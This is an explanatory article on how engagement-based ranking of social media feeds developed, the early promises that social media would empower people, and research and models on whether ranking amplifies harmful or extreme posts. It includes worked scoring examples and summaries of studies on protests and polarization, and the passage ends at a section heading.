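# Social media's early promises of empowerment and the later evidence of harm from amplification, mobs and algorithmic ranking

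## How social media feeds came to be ranked

Social media are websites and apps, such as Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and X (Twitter until July 2023), whose users publish the posts, pictures and videos that other users see. They emerged in the early 2000s, and their founders and many outside observers expected that giving everyone a way to publish would spread knowledge, connection and democracy. Researchers, former employees and human rights investigators have since linked them to harassment, political hostility and, in some countries, mass violence. Much of the dispute is about the feed, the scrolling list of posts that a user sees on opening the app. Early feeds showed the newest posts first, but most large platforms now order posts by predicting which ones each user will react to.

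### From the clock to the prediction

The first social media platforms introduced little new technology. Stevenson (2018), in *From hypertext to hype and back again*, traces user-generated content, personalization and networking features to the web of the 1990s and to bulletin board systems, the online discussion forums that preceded it. Facebook's News Feed, launched in September 2006, gathered friends' updates on one page so users didn't have to visit each friend's profile to find them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), calls this kind of arrangement the subscription model, in which a user picks accounts and receives what they post.

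In 2009 Facebook added the like button and Twitter added the retweet button, which shares someone else's post with one's own followers. Neither site had originally offered resharing within the feed. Once they did, a post could spread from follower to follower, far beyond the people who followed its author. Narayanan calls this the network model. The buttons also gave the companies a running record of who had reacted to what. Measurable reactions such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time are called engagement.

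By 2010 Facebook was ordering its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which took into account how close the user seemed to be to the poster, the item's type and its age. Engineers wrote the rules for closeness and type by hand (photos counted for more than text), and because newer items scored higher, the feed stayed roughly in time order. Facebook soon replaced EdgeRank with a machine-learning model that used past behaviour, rather than engineers' guesses, to work out what each user responded to. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt the scoring around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". Leaked documents later revealed the weights used in that measure.

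Twitter kept showing posts and retweets newest first until February 2016, when it introduced a ranked timeline. Instagram also began ranking posts and gave overload as its reason, since by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

TikTok went further and did not build its main feed around the accounts a user follows. The Chinese company ByteDance launched it in 2016, first in China as Douyin. Its "For You" feed picks videos by predicted interest, whoever made them. According to TikTok (2020), most users spend their time in that feed, and neither an account's follower count nor its earlier successful videos directly affect whether the system recommends its next one.

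The older platforms followed. Instagram changed so quickly in 2022 that users protested and it withdrew some of the changes, but the shift continued. In November 2025 the US judge James Boasberg rejected the Federal Trade Commission's monopoly case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, partly because the two apps had become so similar to TikTok. The court found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends, SpaceDaily reported. People who once opened the app to see a friend's baby picture now "scroll through AI-recommended content", Boasberg wrote in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press.

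### Inside a ranking system

The big platforms' ranking systems are more alike than different, and two companies have described theirs in some detail. TikTok publishes an outline of the steps its system follows. X put the code for its "For You" feed online in January 2026, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported. In August it released ranking code along with the systems that filter out problem posts, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*.

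The system starts by collecting candidate posts. Scoring every post on the platform for every user would take far too long, so a quick, rough search narrows them to a few hundred or a few thousand. X draws on both recent posts from accounts the user follows and promising posts from other accounts. Twitter's 2023 system began the same way, with a step the company called "candidate sourcing", as Fortune (2023) reported.

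Next, a machine-learned model estimates the chance that the user will react to each candidate in each of several ways. TikTok's list includes liking, sharing, commenting, skipping, watching to the end, following the author and tapping the soundtrack. X's model makes about sixty such estimates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), one reader's walkthrough of the code. The estimates are based mostly on past behaviour, and nobody programs in a theory of what people enjoy. Roughly, the model works out how similar users responded to similar posts, and it treats users as similar mainly because they have responded to the same things. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

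The system then combines the estimates into a single number:

score = sum over reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

The company sets the weight according to how much it wants that reaction to count. When the model predicts an amount, such as the seconds a user will spend on a video, the expected amount replaces the probability. The choice of target affects what users see. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to expected watch time.

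Weights can also be negative. In the X code that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* covers, a like carried a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action. The formula doesn't count the reports or likes a post has already received, so people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and announce that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so the predicted probability of one is tiny and needs a large multiplier to affect the score.

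After sorting the posts by score, the system filters and rearranges them. X reduces the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its original value and that of a third to about 44%, and it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. TikTok replaces videos that are too similar to those next to them. Both companies also avoid recommending some posts they consider unsuitable, though they may leave them available to people who look for them or follow the author.

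What users do with the resulting feed becomes training data for the next one. Engineers have to correct for some distortion in this data, since people give more attention to whatever is at the top. Training also tends to favour plentiful reactions over considered ones. In 2016, YouTube researchers explained that they trained their model on completed watches rather than thumbs-up clicks or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more watches. Users have a little direct control over ranking. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, pressing "Show more" or "Show less" on Facebook temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of similar posts.

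Feed-ranking systems are poor at predicting what any one person will engage with. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5 in 100. Narayanan thinks the systems are powerful in the aggregate because they are good at finding posts that will become widely popular and at matching niche material to the people who might want it.

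### Who sets the weights, and why they favour activity

People choose the weights applied to the probabilities that the model learns to predict. When X wrote in 2026 that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its system, it was referring to the prediction step, and the weights were still fixed numbers in a configuration file.

Staff choose between versions with A/B tests. They give a random group of users the changed ranking, leave a control group on the old one, and compare how often each group opens the app, how long they stay and what they do there. Most such tests are short. Facebook ran one for a year and found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it in the long run. A two-week test would have shown only the initial rise. Even a long test can miss damage to public debate, because a ranking change that causes it affects the control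 group too, and the comparison shows no difference. Narayanan calls measuring such harm by experimenting on users "impossible even in theory".

Companies also keep changing their ranking systems, so any finding about what a platform's ranking does applies to a particular time. Mick, who reads each release of X's code with an AI model's help, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

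The plainest reason platforms rank feeds to increase activity is advertising. The large platforms charge most users nothing and sell advertisers space in the feed, so a user who stays longer and comes back more often sees more advertisements. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, point out that Meta has for years warned investors that its revenue could suffer if users "decrease their level of engagement". They also quote a Facebook employee who wrote in 2018 that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever the company switches ranking off. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has denied before Congress that increasing people's time on the site was ever the goal. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, holds that business models drive the decisions of the people who design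 feeds. Narayanan adds a reason that would apply even to a company with no advertisers. Engineers use engagement as a stand-in for larger goals, such as making users glad they joined, because they can measure it for every post within seconds, while the larger goals give no signal about which post to show someone at a given moment.

### Amplification and its baseline

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by predicted engagement, and the most common criticism of it is that it amplifies harmful posts. Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets from a ranking system compared with a stated alternative. In an invented example, if angry posts fill 20 of the top 100 places in a ranked feed and would fill 10 in the alternative, the ranking has doubled their exposure. Without a stated alternative, amplification can't be measured and the claim can't be checked.

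The usual baseline for measuring the effect of ranking is the reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. A user's feed may be full of angry political posts because people are posting more of them that week, because the user follows accounts that write or share them, or because the ranking places them above calmer posts. Posting, following and sharing also shape the chronological feed, so any difference between the two feeds comes from the ranking. Confusing these causes has led to mistakes. Many people blamed YouTube's recommendations for drawing viewers towards extreme channels, until later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recount in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

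Milli and colleagues also note that the baseline does not show whether users like the angrier posts of the people they follow. If they do, the ranking may be giving them what they would have picked for themselves. To test this, researchers have to ask users what they want to see, which is called their stated preferences. Engagement-based ranking relies on their revealed preferences, meaning what their behaviour suggests they want.

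The chronological baseline also isn't neutral, because accounts that already have a wide reach still gain more, and luck still decides much of what spreads. People also learn what does well and post more of it. Narayanan cites research in which American politicians became less civil on Twitter as incivility drew more attention. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one on a single afternoon leaves out any influence the ranking has already had on what people write. For a feed like TikTok's, in which following matters much less, it is hard to say what the baseline should be.

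### Kinds of evidence

Audits are the most direct way to study amplification. Researchers record what a deployed system shows to real or test accounts and compare it with a baseline. An audit alone can show what the ranking selects, but not how that selection affects readers. To measure those effects, researchers run experiments in which they randomly assign some users to a different feed or pay them to leave the platform for a while. Experiments provide the best evidence of cause and effect on individuals over weeks or months, but like A/B tests, they can't detect effects that reach everyone, including the comparison group.

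Researchers use mathematical models and simulations to work out what would happen if users and ranking behaved in specified ways. These can show that a mechanism is possible, and under what conditions, but not whether it operates on Facebook. Internal company documents record what employees measured, what they concluded, and which changes their managers accepted or rejected. Some contain results that no outsider could have obtained, but the public has only the documents that leaked or that courts and legislators forced companies to release.

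In case reports, journalists, courts and human rights investigators reconstruct particular events, such as a harassment campaign or a massacre. They can trace who posted what and how the company responded, and they can examine harms too rare or too serious to study by experiment. But they can seldom establish what would have happened without the platform. Surveys collect people's own accounts of what they have seen, how it affected them and what they would have preferred, which click logs don't contain.

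## The early promises and the evidence for them

The people who made the big promises about social media had almost none of this evidence at the time. They reasoned from what the technology had made easier and from a few striking events. They also treated several separate claims as one: that people ignored by newspapers and television would get a voice, that groups would organise more easily, that citizens would be better informed, and that friends would grow closer. Some of these claims have held up much better than others.

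### What was promised

The boldest promise of empowerment predates social media platforms. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, was furious about a new US telecommunications law that made indecent speech online a crime. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told governments they had no authority over the internet and promised a world "where anyone, anywhere may express his or her beliefs" without fear. Nobody there would be privileged by race, wealth or military force. Barlow expected users to deal with wrongdoing themselves, through ethics, self-interest and the Golden Rule, but didn't explain how. He still stood by the declaration twenty years later, according to Greenberg (2016) in *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*.

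Clay Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, made an economic argument in *Here Comes Everybody* (2008). Getting a large group to do something used to take an organisation, with managers and an office, and many things groups might have done weren't worth the expense. Once anyone could message hundreds of people for nothing, groups could form that no organisation would have bothered to run. Shirky was more cautious than his reputation suggests. In *The Political Power of Social Media* (2011), he began with a 2001 protest in Manila against the Philippine president, Joseph Estrada, but argued that the real potential lay in strengthening civil society over years and decades. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Information Doesn't Want to be Free, People Do* (2011), he judged that digital tools "probably do not hurt in the short run" and might help democracy in the long run.

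The US government turned the idea into policy. In *Internet Freedom*, a speech she gave as secretary of state, Clinton (2010) proposed a "freedom to connect", meaning that governments should not stop people from reaching the internet or each other. Her examples included an unemployed engineer in Colombia whose protests against the FARC guerrillas drew 12 million people in 190 cities. She also warned that governments could use the same networks to crush dissent. A year later, in *Internet Rights and Wrongs*, Clinton (2011) reported more than $20 million in grants over three years to people fighting internet repression and promised over $25 million more. She predicted that false ideas "tend to fade away" in open debate, though slowly.

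Twitter had started with humbler aims. Its co-founder Biz Stone recalled in WGBH's *On Its 7th Birthday, Is Twitter Still the Free Speech Party* (2013) that one of the earliest tweets announced that Evan Williams was wine tasting in Napa. By January 2011, when Egypt cut off its internet, the company was describing free expression as essential to its purpose. Twitter's *The Tweets Must Flow* committed it to keeping information moving regardless of its view of the content, with narrow exceptions such as spam and illegal posts. The company's reasons were that free expression is a human right and that, in practice, it could not review all of the more than 100 million tweets sent each day. A year later Twitter (2012) acknowledged that it would be entering countries with narrower ideas of free expression, and it began withholding some tweets country by country.

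Mark Zuckerberg expressed most of these hopes in one letter, included in the prospectus Facebook filed in February 2012 to sell shares. In *Facebook IPO*, Zuckerberg (2012) wrote that Facebook existed to make the world more open and connected and to "give everyone a voice". He predicted that more sharing would strengthen relationships and expose people to more diverse perspectives, and that governments would respond to people directly, without "intermediaries controlled by a select few". As evidence, he mainly cited Facebook's scale, saying that 800 million people had mapped more than 100 billion connections. He did not mention ranking, although Facebook was already choosing which friends' posts each user saw first.

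### Iran, Tunisia and Egypt

In June 2009 crowds in Iran marched against the official result of the presidential election, and Western commentators called it a Twitter revolution. Very few Iranians were on Twitter. Al Jazeera could confirm only sixty active accounts in Tehran, and six after the government clamped down, according to Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion* (2011). Prospect's *The Net Advantage* described protesters relying mostly on mobile phones and using Twitter mainly to reach Western audiences. Phone footage of the killing of a young woman, Neda Agha-Soltan, spread worldwide within hours. According to Clinton, the Revolutionary Guard tracked protesters through their online profiles, and the protests ended after raids, mass arrests, torture and shootings.

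The outcome was different in Tunisia, where Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor, set himself on fire in December 2010 after officials confiscated his goods. State television ignored the protests that followed, but residents filmed them and posted the videos on Facebook, and Al Jazeera rebroadcast the videos by satellite to people who had never used Facebook. President Ben Ali fled the country in January 2011.

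The Egyptian case made the strongest impression abroad, largely because of Wael Ghonim, a Google marketing executive. In 2010 he anonymously set up a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said", after a young man police had beaten to death in Alexandria. The page gathered hundreds of thousands of followers, and Ghonim used it to call for a protest on 25 January 2011. Security officers seized him two days after the protest and held him for eleven days. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. That day Ghonim told CNN that the revolution had started on Facebook and that giving a society the internet was enough to free it.

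A survey of about a thousand people who had joined the Tahrir Square protests in Cairo offers some support for this account (Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson, *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest*, 2012). Nearly half had first heard about the protests face to face, 28% through Facebook, and hardly anyone through Twitter. People who used social media were much more likely to have come on the first day, when protesting was most dangerous and numbers mattered most. But the sample wasn't random, and people who were already keen to protest may have gone online to find others like them.

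The government's internet shutdown failed to stop the protests. People organised by flyer and word of mouth, and some used fax machines and dial-up modems to reach the outside world. Navid Hassanpour, in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), argues that the shutdown even helped the uprising, because people went into the streets to find out what was happening and protests broke out in more places. So by late January the crowds no longer needed Facebook, but a single uprising can't show whether they would have formed without it. Clinton said of Egypt and Iran that "the internet did not do any of those things; people did", and that people in both countries had acted out of deep frustration.

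Egypt's army removed the country's first freely elected president in 2013, and the government that followed was harsher than Mubarak's. In a 2015 TED talk, Ghonim returned to his earlier claim about liberating a society and said, "I was wrong." He said the tool that had united Egyptians against a dictator had later divided them. He complained that nobody could stop rumours, that people talked only to those who agreed with them, and that discussions quickly turned into angry mobs.

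### Morozov's objection

Morozov, a writer born in Belarus, had argued against internet optimism before Mubarak fell. He mainly argued that authoritarian governments use the internet too, and have more money and staff to do it with. Secret police could now read the names of an activist's friends off a social network instead of following him for weeks, or torturing him, to learn them. Iranian authorities posted photographs of protesters online and asked the public to identify them. Governments could pay people to post in their favour, which is cheaper than censorship and harder to spot. Morozov also thought the US government was endangering the people it wanted to help, because its enthusiasm for Facebook and Twitter made anyone who used them to organise look like an American agent.

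Morozov also argued that most people with free access go online for fun, and that a government may lose little by letting them. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested something close to this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They gave university students in Beijing free use of a tool for getting around censorship, much like those the State Department was funding. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. But when the researchers also paid students for a while to learn what was in the foreign news, many kept reading after the payments stopped, and their views of the government became more critical. Morozov was right that access alone did very little, but the students' lack of interest was not permanent.

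### Votes and protests

Malcolm Gladwell raised a different objection in a 2010 *New Yorker* essay, arguing that risky protest depends on close friends, whereas social media mostly connects acquaintances. In a reply quoted by The Wilson Quarterly (2011), Shirky called this "correct but not central", since committed people could still use the tools well. A huge experiment on Facebook soon provided some support for both views.

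For *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond, Fariss and colleagues worked with Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million adult users saw a notice at the top of the News Feed with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. A second group of 611,000 saw the notice without the friends' faces, and a control group of 613,000 saw nothing. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted.

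Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than in the control group. The notice without faces had no effect. The researchers also compared the friends of people in the different groups, and estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Nearly all of the indirect effect passed between close friends, who made up only 7% of Facebook friendships and probably also knew each other in person. This fits Gladwell's view of how influence works, and it also means that a website can trigger that influence.

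A repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election produced a smaller estimate. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) estimated the direct effect at 0.24 percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from almost zero to 0.44, and the total at about 270,000 extra votes. The notice at the top of the page again increased voting among users' close friends, but stories in the News Feed about friends who had voted did not.

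Both experiments are good evidence that an online message can change what people do offline. They are weaker evidence for the promise that ordinary people would gain power, because the company sent the message and decided who would see it. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a laboratory study from 2026, estimates that repeated reminders from a big platform could bring out two to three million extra US voters. But it measured what people said they intended to do, so the field experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect.

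Protest is harder to study because towns where many people use social media differ from other towns in other ways too. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) addresses this problem using the history of VK, Russia's largest social network. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, just after studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and its first members were mostly his fellow students, who drew in friends and relatives back home. Towns that happened to send more students there while Durov was studying therefore got VK early and still had more users in 2011. Towns that sent their students a few years earlier or later had no such advantage. The comparison works if nothing else about those years affected a town's later politics.

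In December 2011, protests over a fraudulent parliamentary election broke out across Russia. Researchers used data on 625 cities to estimate that 10% more users of the social network VK raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK's later spread did not predict where people had protested before it existed, which suggests that the cities where it spread weren't simply more prone to protest.

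The details support Shirky's argument that social media makes organising easier more than they support the hope that it would inform people. Activists set up VK groups for almost every protest city and used them to share practical arrangements. The effect was larger in big cities, where it is harder to coordinate. Cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had smaller protests, even though people on both networks were discussing the fraud. VK made people, if anything, more likely to vote for the government.

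These estimates are less certain than they first appeared. *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) reports that the original analysis used wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which introduced errors into two control variables, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the two distances varied almost identically across cities, and once the analysis included both, students' home towns no longer predicted VK use well enough to estimate its effect on protests. The corrigendum attributes this to the overlap between the two distances. The results return if the analysis keeps only one distance or uses driving distances, which the researchers prefer. That explanation is plausible, and the direct link between students' home towns and protests survived the correction. Still, the researchers chose the fix after seeing the problem, and the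 size of the effect is very uncertain. In one corrected version, the plausible range runs from under half the central estimate to more than four times it.

The later summary *Social media and protest participation* (2023) also warns that the protests took the Russian government by surprise. A government that expects protests can censor calls to gather or flood the network with its own messages. Easier coordination also helps people nobody meant to empower, and other research on VK links it to hate crime.

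### Crowds without organisations

Tufekci, a Turkish-born sociologist who spent time with protesters in Cairo and Istanbul, accepted that social media helps crowds gather, but argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that this ease leaves movements weak. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent about six months arranging buses, food and loudspeakers and arguing about who would speak. By the end they had people who trusted one another and a way of settling disputes, and politicians watching the march could tell that the movement was able to do other things. A crowd that forms in a week through a hashtag may be just as big without having developed these strengths.

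Such a movement struggles when it has to change course. When the Turkish government offered talks to the protesters occupying Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013, they had no accepted way to choose delegates or to commit everyone else to a deal. Tufekci calls the result a "tactical freeze", in which a movement repeats the tactic that first brought people together because nobody has the authority to pick another. Technology was only part of the cause, since many of the protesters liked having no leaders, often for good reasons.

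Her argument fits the Arab Spring fairly well. Tunisia had a strong trade union federation, which joined three other organisations in 2013 to broker a settlement between the parties, and its democracy lasted until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021. In Egypt the best-organised groups were the army and the Muslim Brotherhood, and the young people who had filled Tahrir Square lost out to both. Erica Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to bring down a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% of those since 2010. Chenoweth lists reliance on digital organising among the likely causes, along with governments that have learned how to respond, but nobody has separated the effects of the two.

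### Who got a voice

The promise of a voice for people whom the older media ignored has been fulfilled better than the others. The activist Tarana Burke began using the phrase "Me Too" in 2006 to support survivors of sexual violence. In October 2017, after newspapers reported accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, the actor Alyssa Milano asked women on Twitter to reply with those words if someone had harassed or assaulted them. The Pew Research Center counted more than 19 million uses of the hashtag on Twitter in the following year. In *The Effects of Social Movements*, Ro'ee Levy and Martin Mattsson compared police reports of sexual crimes with reports of other crimes, in countries where #MeToo drew strong interest and countries where it did not. They estimate that the movement raised reporting of sexual crimes by about 10% in its first six months. Much of #MeToo's influence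 came from newspaper investigations and the involvement of famous people, but millions of the people who spoke had no other way to reach the public.

A single post can matter as much. In May 2020, Minneapolis police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". Darnella Frazier, who was seventeen, had filmed an officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck, and she posted the video on Facebook. A jury convicted the officer of murder the next year.

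However, people who can post are not necessarily heard. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), Stefan Wojcik and Adam Hughes of Pew found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults.

### Information and friendship

Zuckerberg's prediction about diverse perspectives was partly right. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016), Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao examined the browsing records of 50,000 Americans. The news articles people reached through social media were more politically one-sided than those they found by going straight to a news site. But social media also brought them more articles from the side they liked less. Both effects were modest because most people went directly to their favourite mainstream sites.

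Clinton's expectation that false ideas would fade has less support. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had judged true or false. Users were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones, even after the researchers controlled for differences between accounts. Fact-checkers pick stories that are already attracting attention, so the figure may not apply to ordinary news, and the study measured sharing rather than belief. Still, it offers no evidence that open debate alone will get rid of falsehoods.

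Whether the claim about closer ties holds depends on what people do on the site. Moira Burke, a researcher at Facebook, and Robert Kraut followed 1,910 users for *The Relationship Between Facebook Use and Well-Being Depends on Communication Type and Tie Strength* (2016). People who received more personal comments and messages from close friends reported feeling better over the following months. Receiving likes or reading posts that friends had written for everybody made no such difference. Zuckerberg's claim may well have been true of Facebook as a way to write to friends, but it is much less informative about the later version, where people spend only a small part of their time on friends' posts.

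### Responsive governments, self-rule and the argument in 2019

Researchers have rarely tested the promise that governments would become more responsive. Pedro Bessone, Filipe Campante and colleagues came close to testing it in *Social Media and the Behavior of Politicians* (2022), which followed members of Brazil's Congress as fast mobile internet reached one town after another. The politicians posted more on Facebook about newly connected towns, but mentioned them less in speeches and sent them less money. Talking to voters online seems to have become an easy substitute for doing things for them.

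The big commercial platforms hardly tested Barlow's hope that users would govern themselves. From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its rules, but the result bound the company only if 30% of users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, and 88% opposed a plan that included ending the votes. Turnout was far below the threshold, which was then around 300 million, so Facebook went ahead with the plan.

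Zuckerberg restated the case for "voice" in October 2019, in a speech at Georgetown University titled *Standing for Voice and Free Expression*. He said that people who could speak to large audiences without going through newspapers or politicians had become a "Fifth Estate", and pointed to #MeToo and Black Lives Matter. He accepted that Facebook should remove posts that could cause real danger, and described its work against fake accounts and foreign interference. But he defended its decision not to fact-check politicians' advertisements, because he didn't think a private company should censor them.

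Zuckerberg's argument had changed since 2012. His letter to investors that year had mostly predicted benefits, such as better-informed people and more responsive governments, and evidence could count against those predictions. At Georgetown he relied much more on the principle that companies should be slow to stop people speaking. That principle covers what people may post, but not which posts Facebook should show to millions of others.

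## Models of why ranking by engagement can favour harmful posts

Platforms rank posts by adding up weighted predictions of engagement, and nobody has to judge whether a post is good or bad. The ranking can therefore cause harm that nobody intended. Researchers have modelled several ways this could happen, and some have tested parts of their models on real people.

### A worked example

In an invented example, Post A is a friend's holiday photo, and a user has a 10% chance of liking it and a 0.5% chance of replying. Post B is an insult aimed at supporters of a political party, and the same user has a 4% chance of liking it and a 2% chance of replying. The company wants people to talk to each other, so it gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 15.

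Post A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 15 = 0.175

Post B: 0.04 × 1 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.34

The insult ranks first, with nearly twice the photo's score. If replies have a weight of only 2, the photo ranks first, with a score of 0.11 to the insult's 0.08. The order flips at a reply weight of 4, so a company that raised the weight from 3 to 5 to encourage conversation would also start ranking the insult above the photo.

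Companies can try to correct for this with negative weights. Under the weights in X's 2026 code (0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report), post B scores 0.12 and post A 0.075. If the user also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting post B, its score falls to about −0.11, below post A's. But the system makes a separate prediction for each user. People who dislike the party are unlikely to report the insult, so they would probably still see it first.

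The example illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Replies may be a fair sign of friendly conversation as long as nobody selects posts for them. But a ranking system picks the few highest-scoring posts out of thousands, and many posts draw a lot of replies for other reasons, such as starting a fight. Replies can therefore become a worse sign of friendly conversation even if nobody changes what they post, and the problem grows if people notice which posts do well and write more of them.

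### Users at odds with themselves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can be wrong to infer what they like from what they engage with. People who reply to insults, for example, may not like being shown them. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

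Each user in their model has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's judgement counts as what the user really wants. After each item in the feed, there is a probability p that the impulsive side wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to leave. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average, for a user who visits at all:

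items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the user's considered side still benefits from the feed. The second part covers the time after that, when the user scrolls only on impulse and every item is a pure loss.

As an invented example, suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. With no impulsive pull, the user views 10 items and gains 5 units. If p is 0.8, the user views 14 items and gains only 1 unit. When p reaches about 0.83, the user views 15 items and gains nothing. Any further increase makes the visit a net loss, so the user's considered side chooses not to visit. A company that measured only how long people stayed would see steady improvement until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if p is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises viewing always leaves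 the user with no benefit. They liken quitting in the model to heavy users suddenly announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

Sessions can also lengthen because the platform has found better material, which raises v and q and so increases both viewing and benefit. The company can't tell from session lengths which of the two has happened. Removing everything that is hard to put down wouldn't help users either, since such material is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that in the same example v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user's benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls after that, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the user is viewing nearly 19 items.

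Measurement is needed to tell whether real feeds are past that point, and researchers have since found gaps between what users say they want and what their feeds show them. The model also covers only harm to the person scrolling. Harm to the people post B insults doesn't count against the user's benefit, whichever side of the user is in charge.

### One reader's likes and the next reader's list

Reactions to a post also affect who sees it next. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small model of this feedback loop and then ran it with real people.

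The model has ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions from strongly left to strongly right. Users arrive one at a time, see the articles in a ranked list, click on one, and may then like or share it. The model assumes that people click more on articles near the top, that they prefer articles from their own side, and that people with strong views like and share more. To test these assumptions and measure the effects, the researchers showed randomly ordered lists to 432 Americans. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth. People with strong views liked or shared about half the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40% for everyone else.

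After each click, the system adds points to the article and sorts the list again. A click is worth 1 point, and a like or share adds a further η points. The left, the centre and the right each have a list, and a second setting, λ, controls how much of a reader's points count on the other groups' lists:

points on the reader's own group's list = 1, or 1 + η with a like or share

points on the other groups' lists = (1 − λ) × the same amount

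When λ is 0, everyone in effect shares one list. When λ is 1, each group's list ignores everybody else.

Suppose η is 100 and λ is 1. Someone with strongly right-wing views clicks on a strongly right-wing article and shares it, which adds 101 points to that article on the right's list. Moderate readers would need 101 clicks without a like or share to add as many points to another article. The shared article moves up the list, so the next right-leaning reader, who may be a moderate, is more likely to click on it and add more points. Moderates end up reading what the most committed people on their side chose to share, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

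In the simulations, raising either setting made people click on more extreme articles and widened the gap between what the left and the right clicked on. Personalization (λ) had the larger effect. The researchers then had 1,534 people use lists that updated as they clicked. Some saw shared lists that counted only clicks, while others saw lists with η at 100 and λ at 1. The lists with those settings raised clicks on the most extreme articles from people's own side by about 20% on both left and right, mostly in place of clicks on centrist articles. Strongly right-wing articles had an average position of 7.7 out of 10 on the shared lists, but rose to 3.2 on the right's own lists, ahead of every other category. The left's lists changed less. Moderately left-wing articles replaced centrist ones at the top, and strongly left-wing articles rose only from 6.0 to 4.1.

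This is good evidence that the loop can work on real people, and the simulations predicted fairly well which topics would shift most. The experiment didn't measure how strong the loop is on any actual platform. It also changed both settings at once, so only the simulations separate their effects. There were three lists for each topic and setting, too few for a statistical test that treats each list as one observation. The label "extreme" is broad, because the top category on each side included outlets that the rating site Ground News calls only "Left" or "Right". A shift towards those outlets may do no harm, and the experiment measured what people clicked on but didn't test whether their opinions changed.

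### What people learn to post

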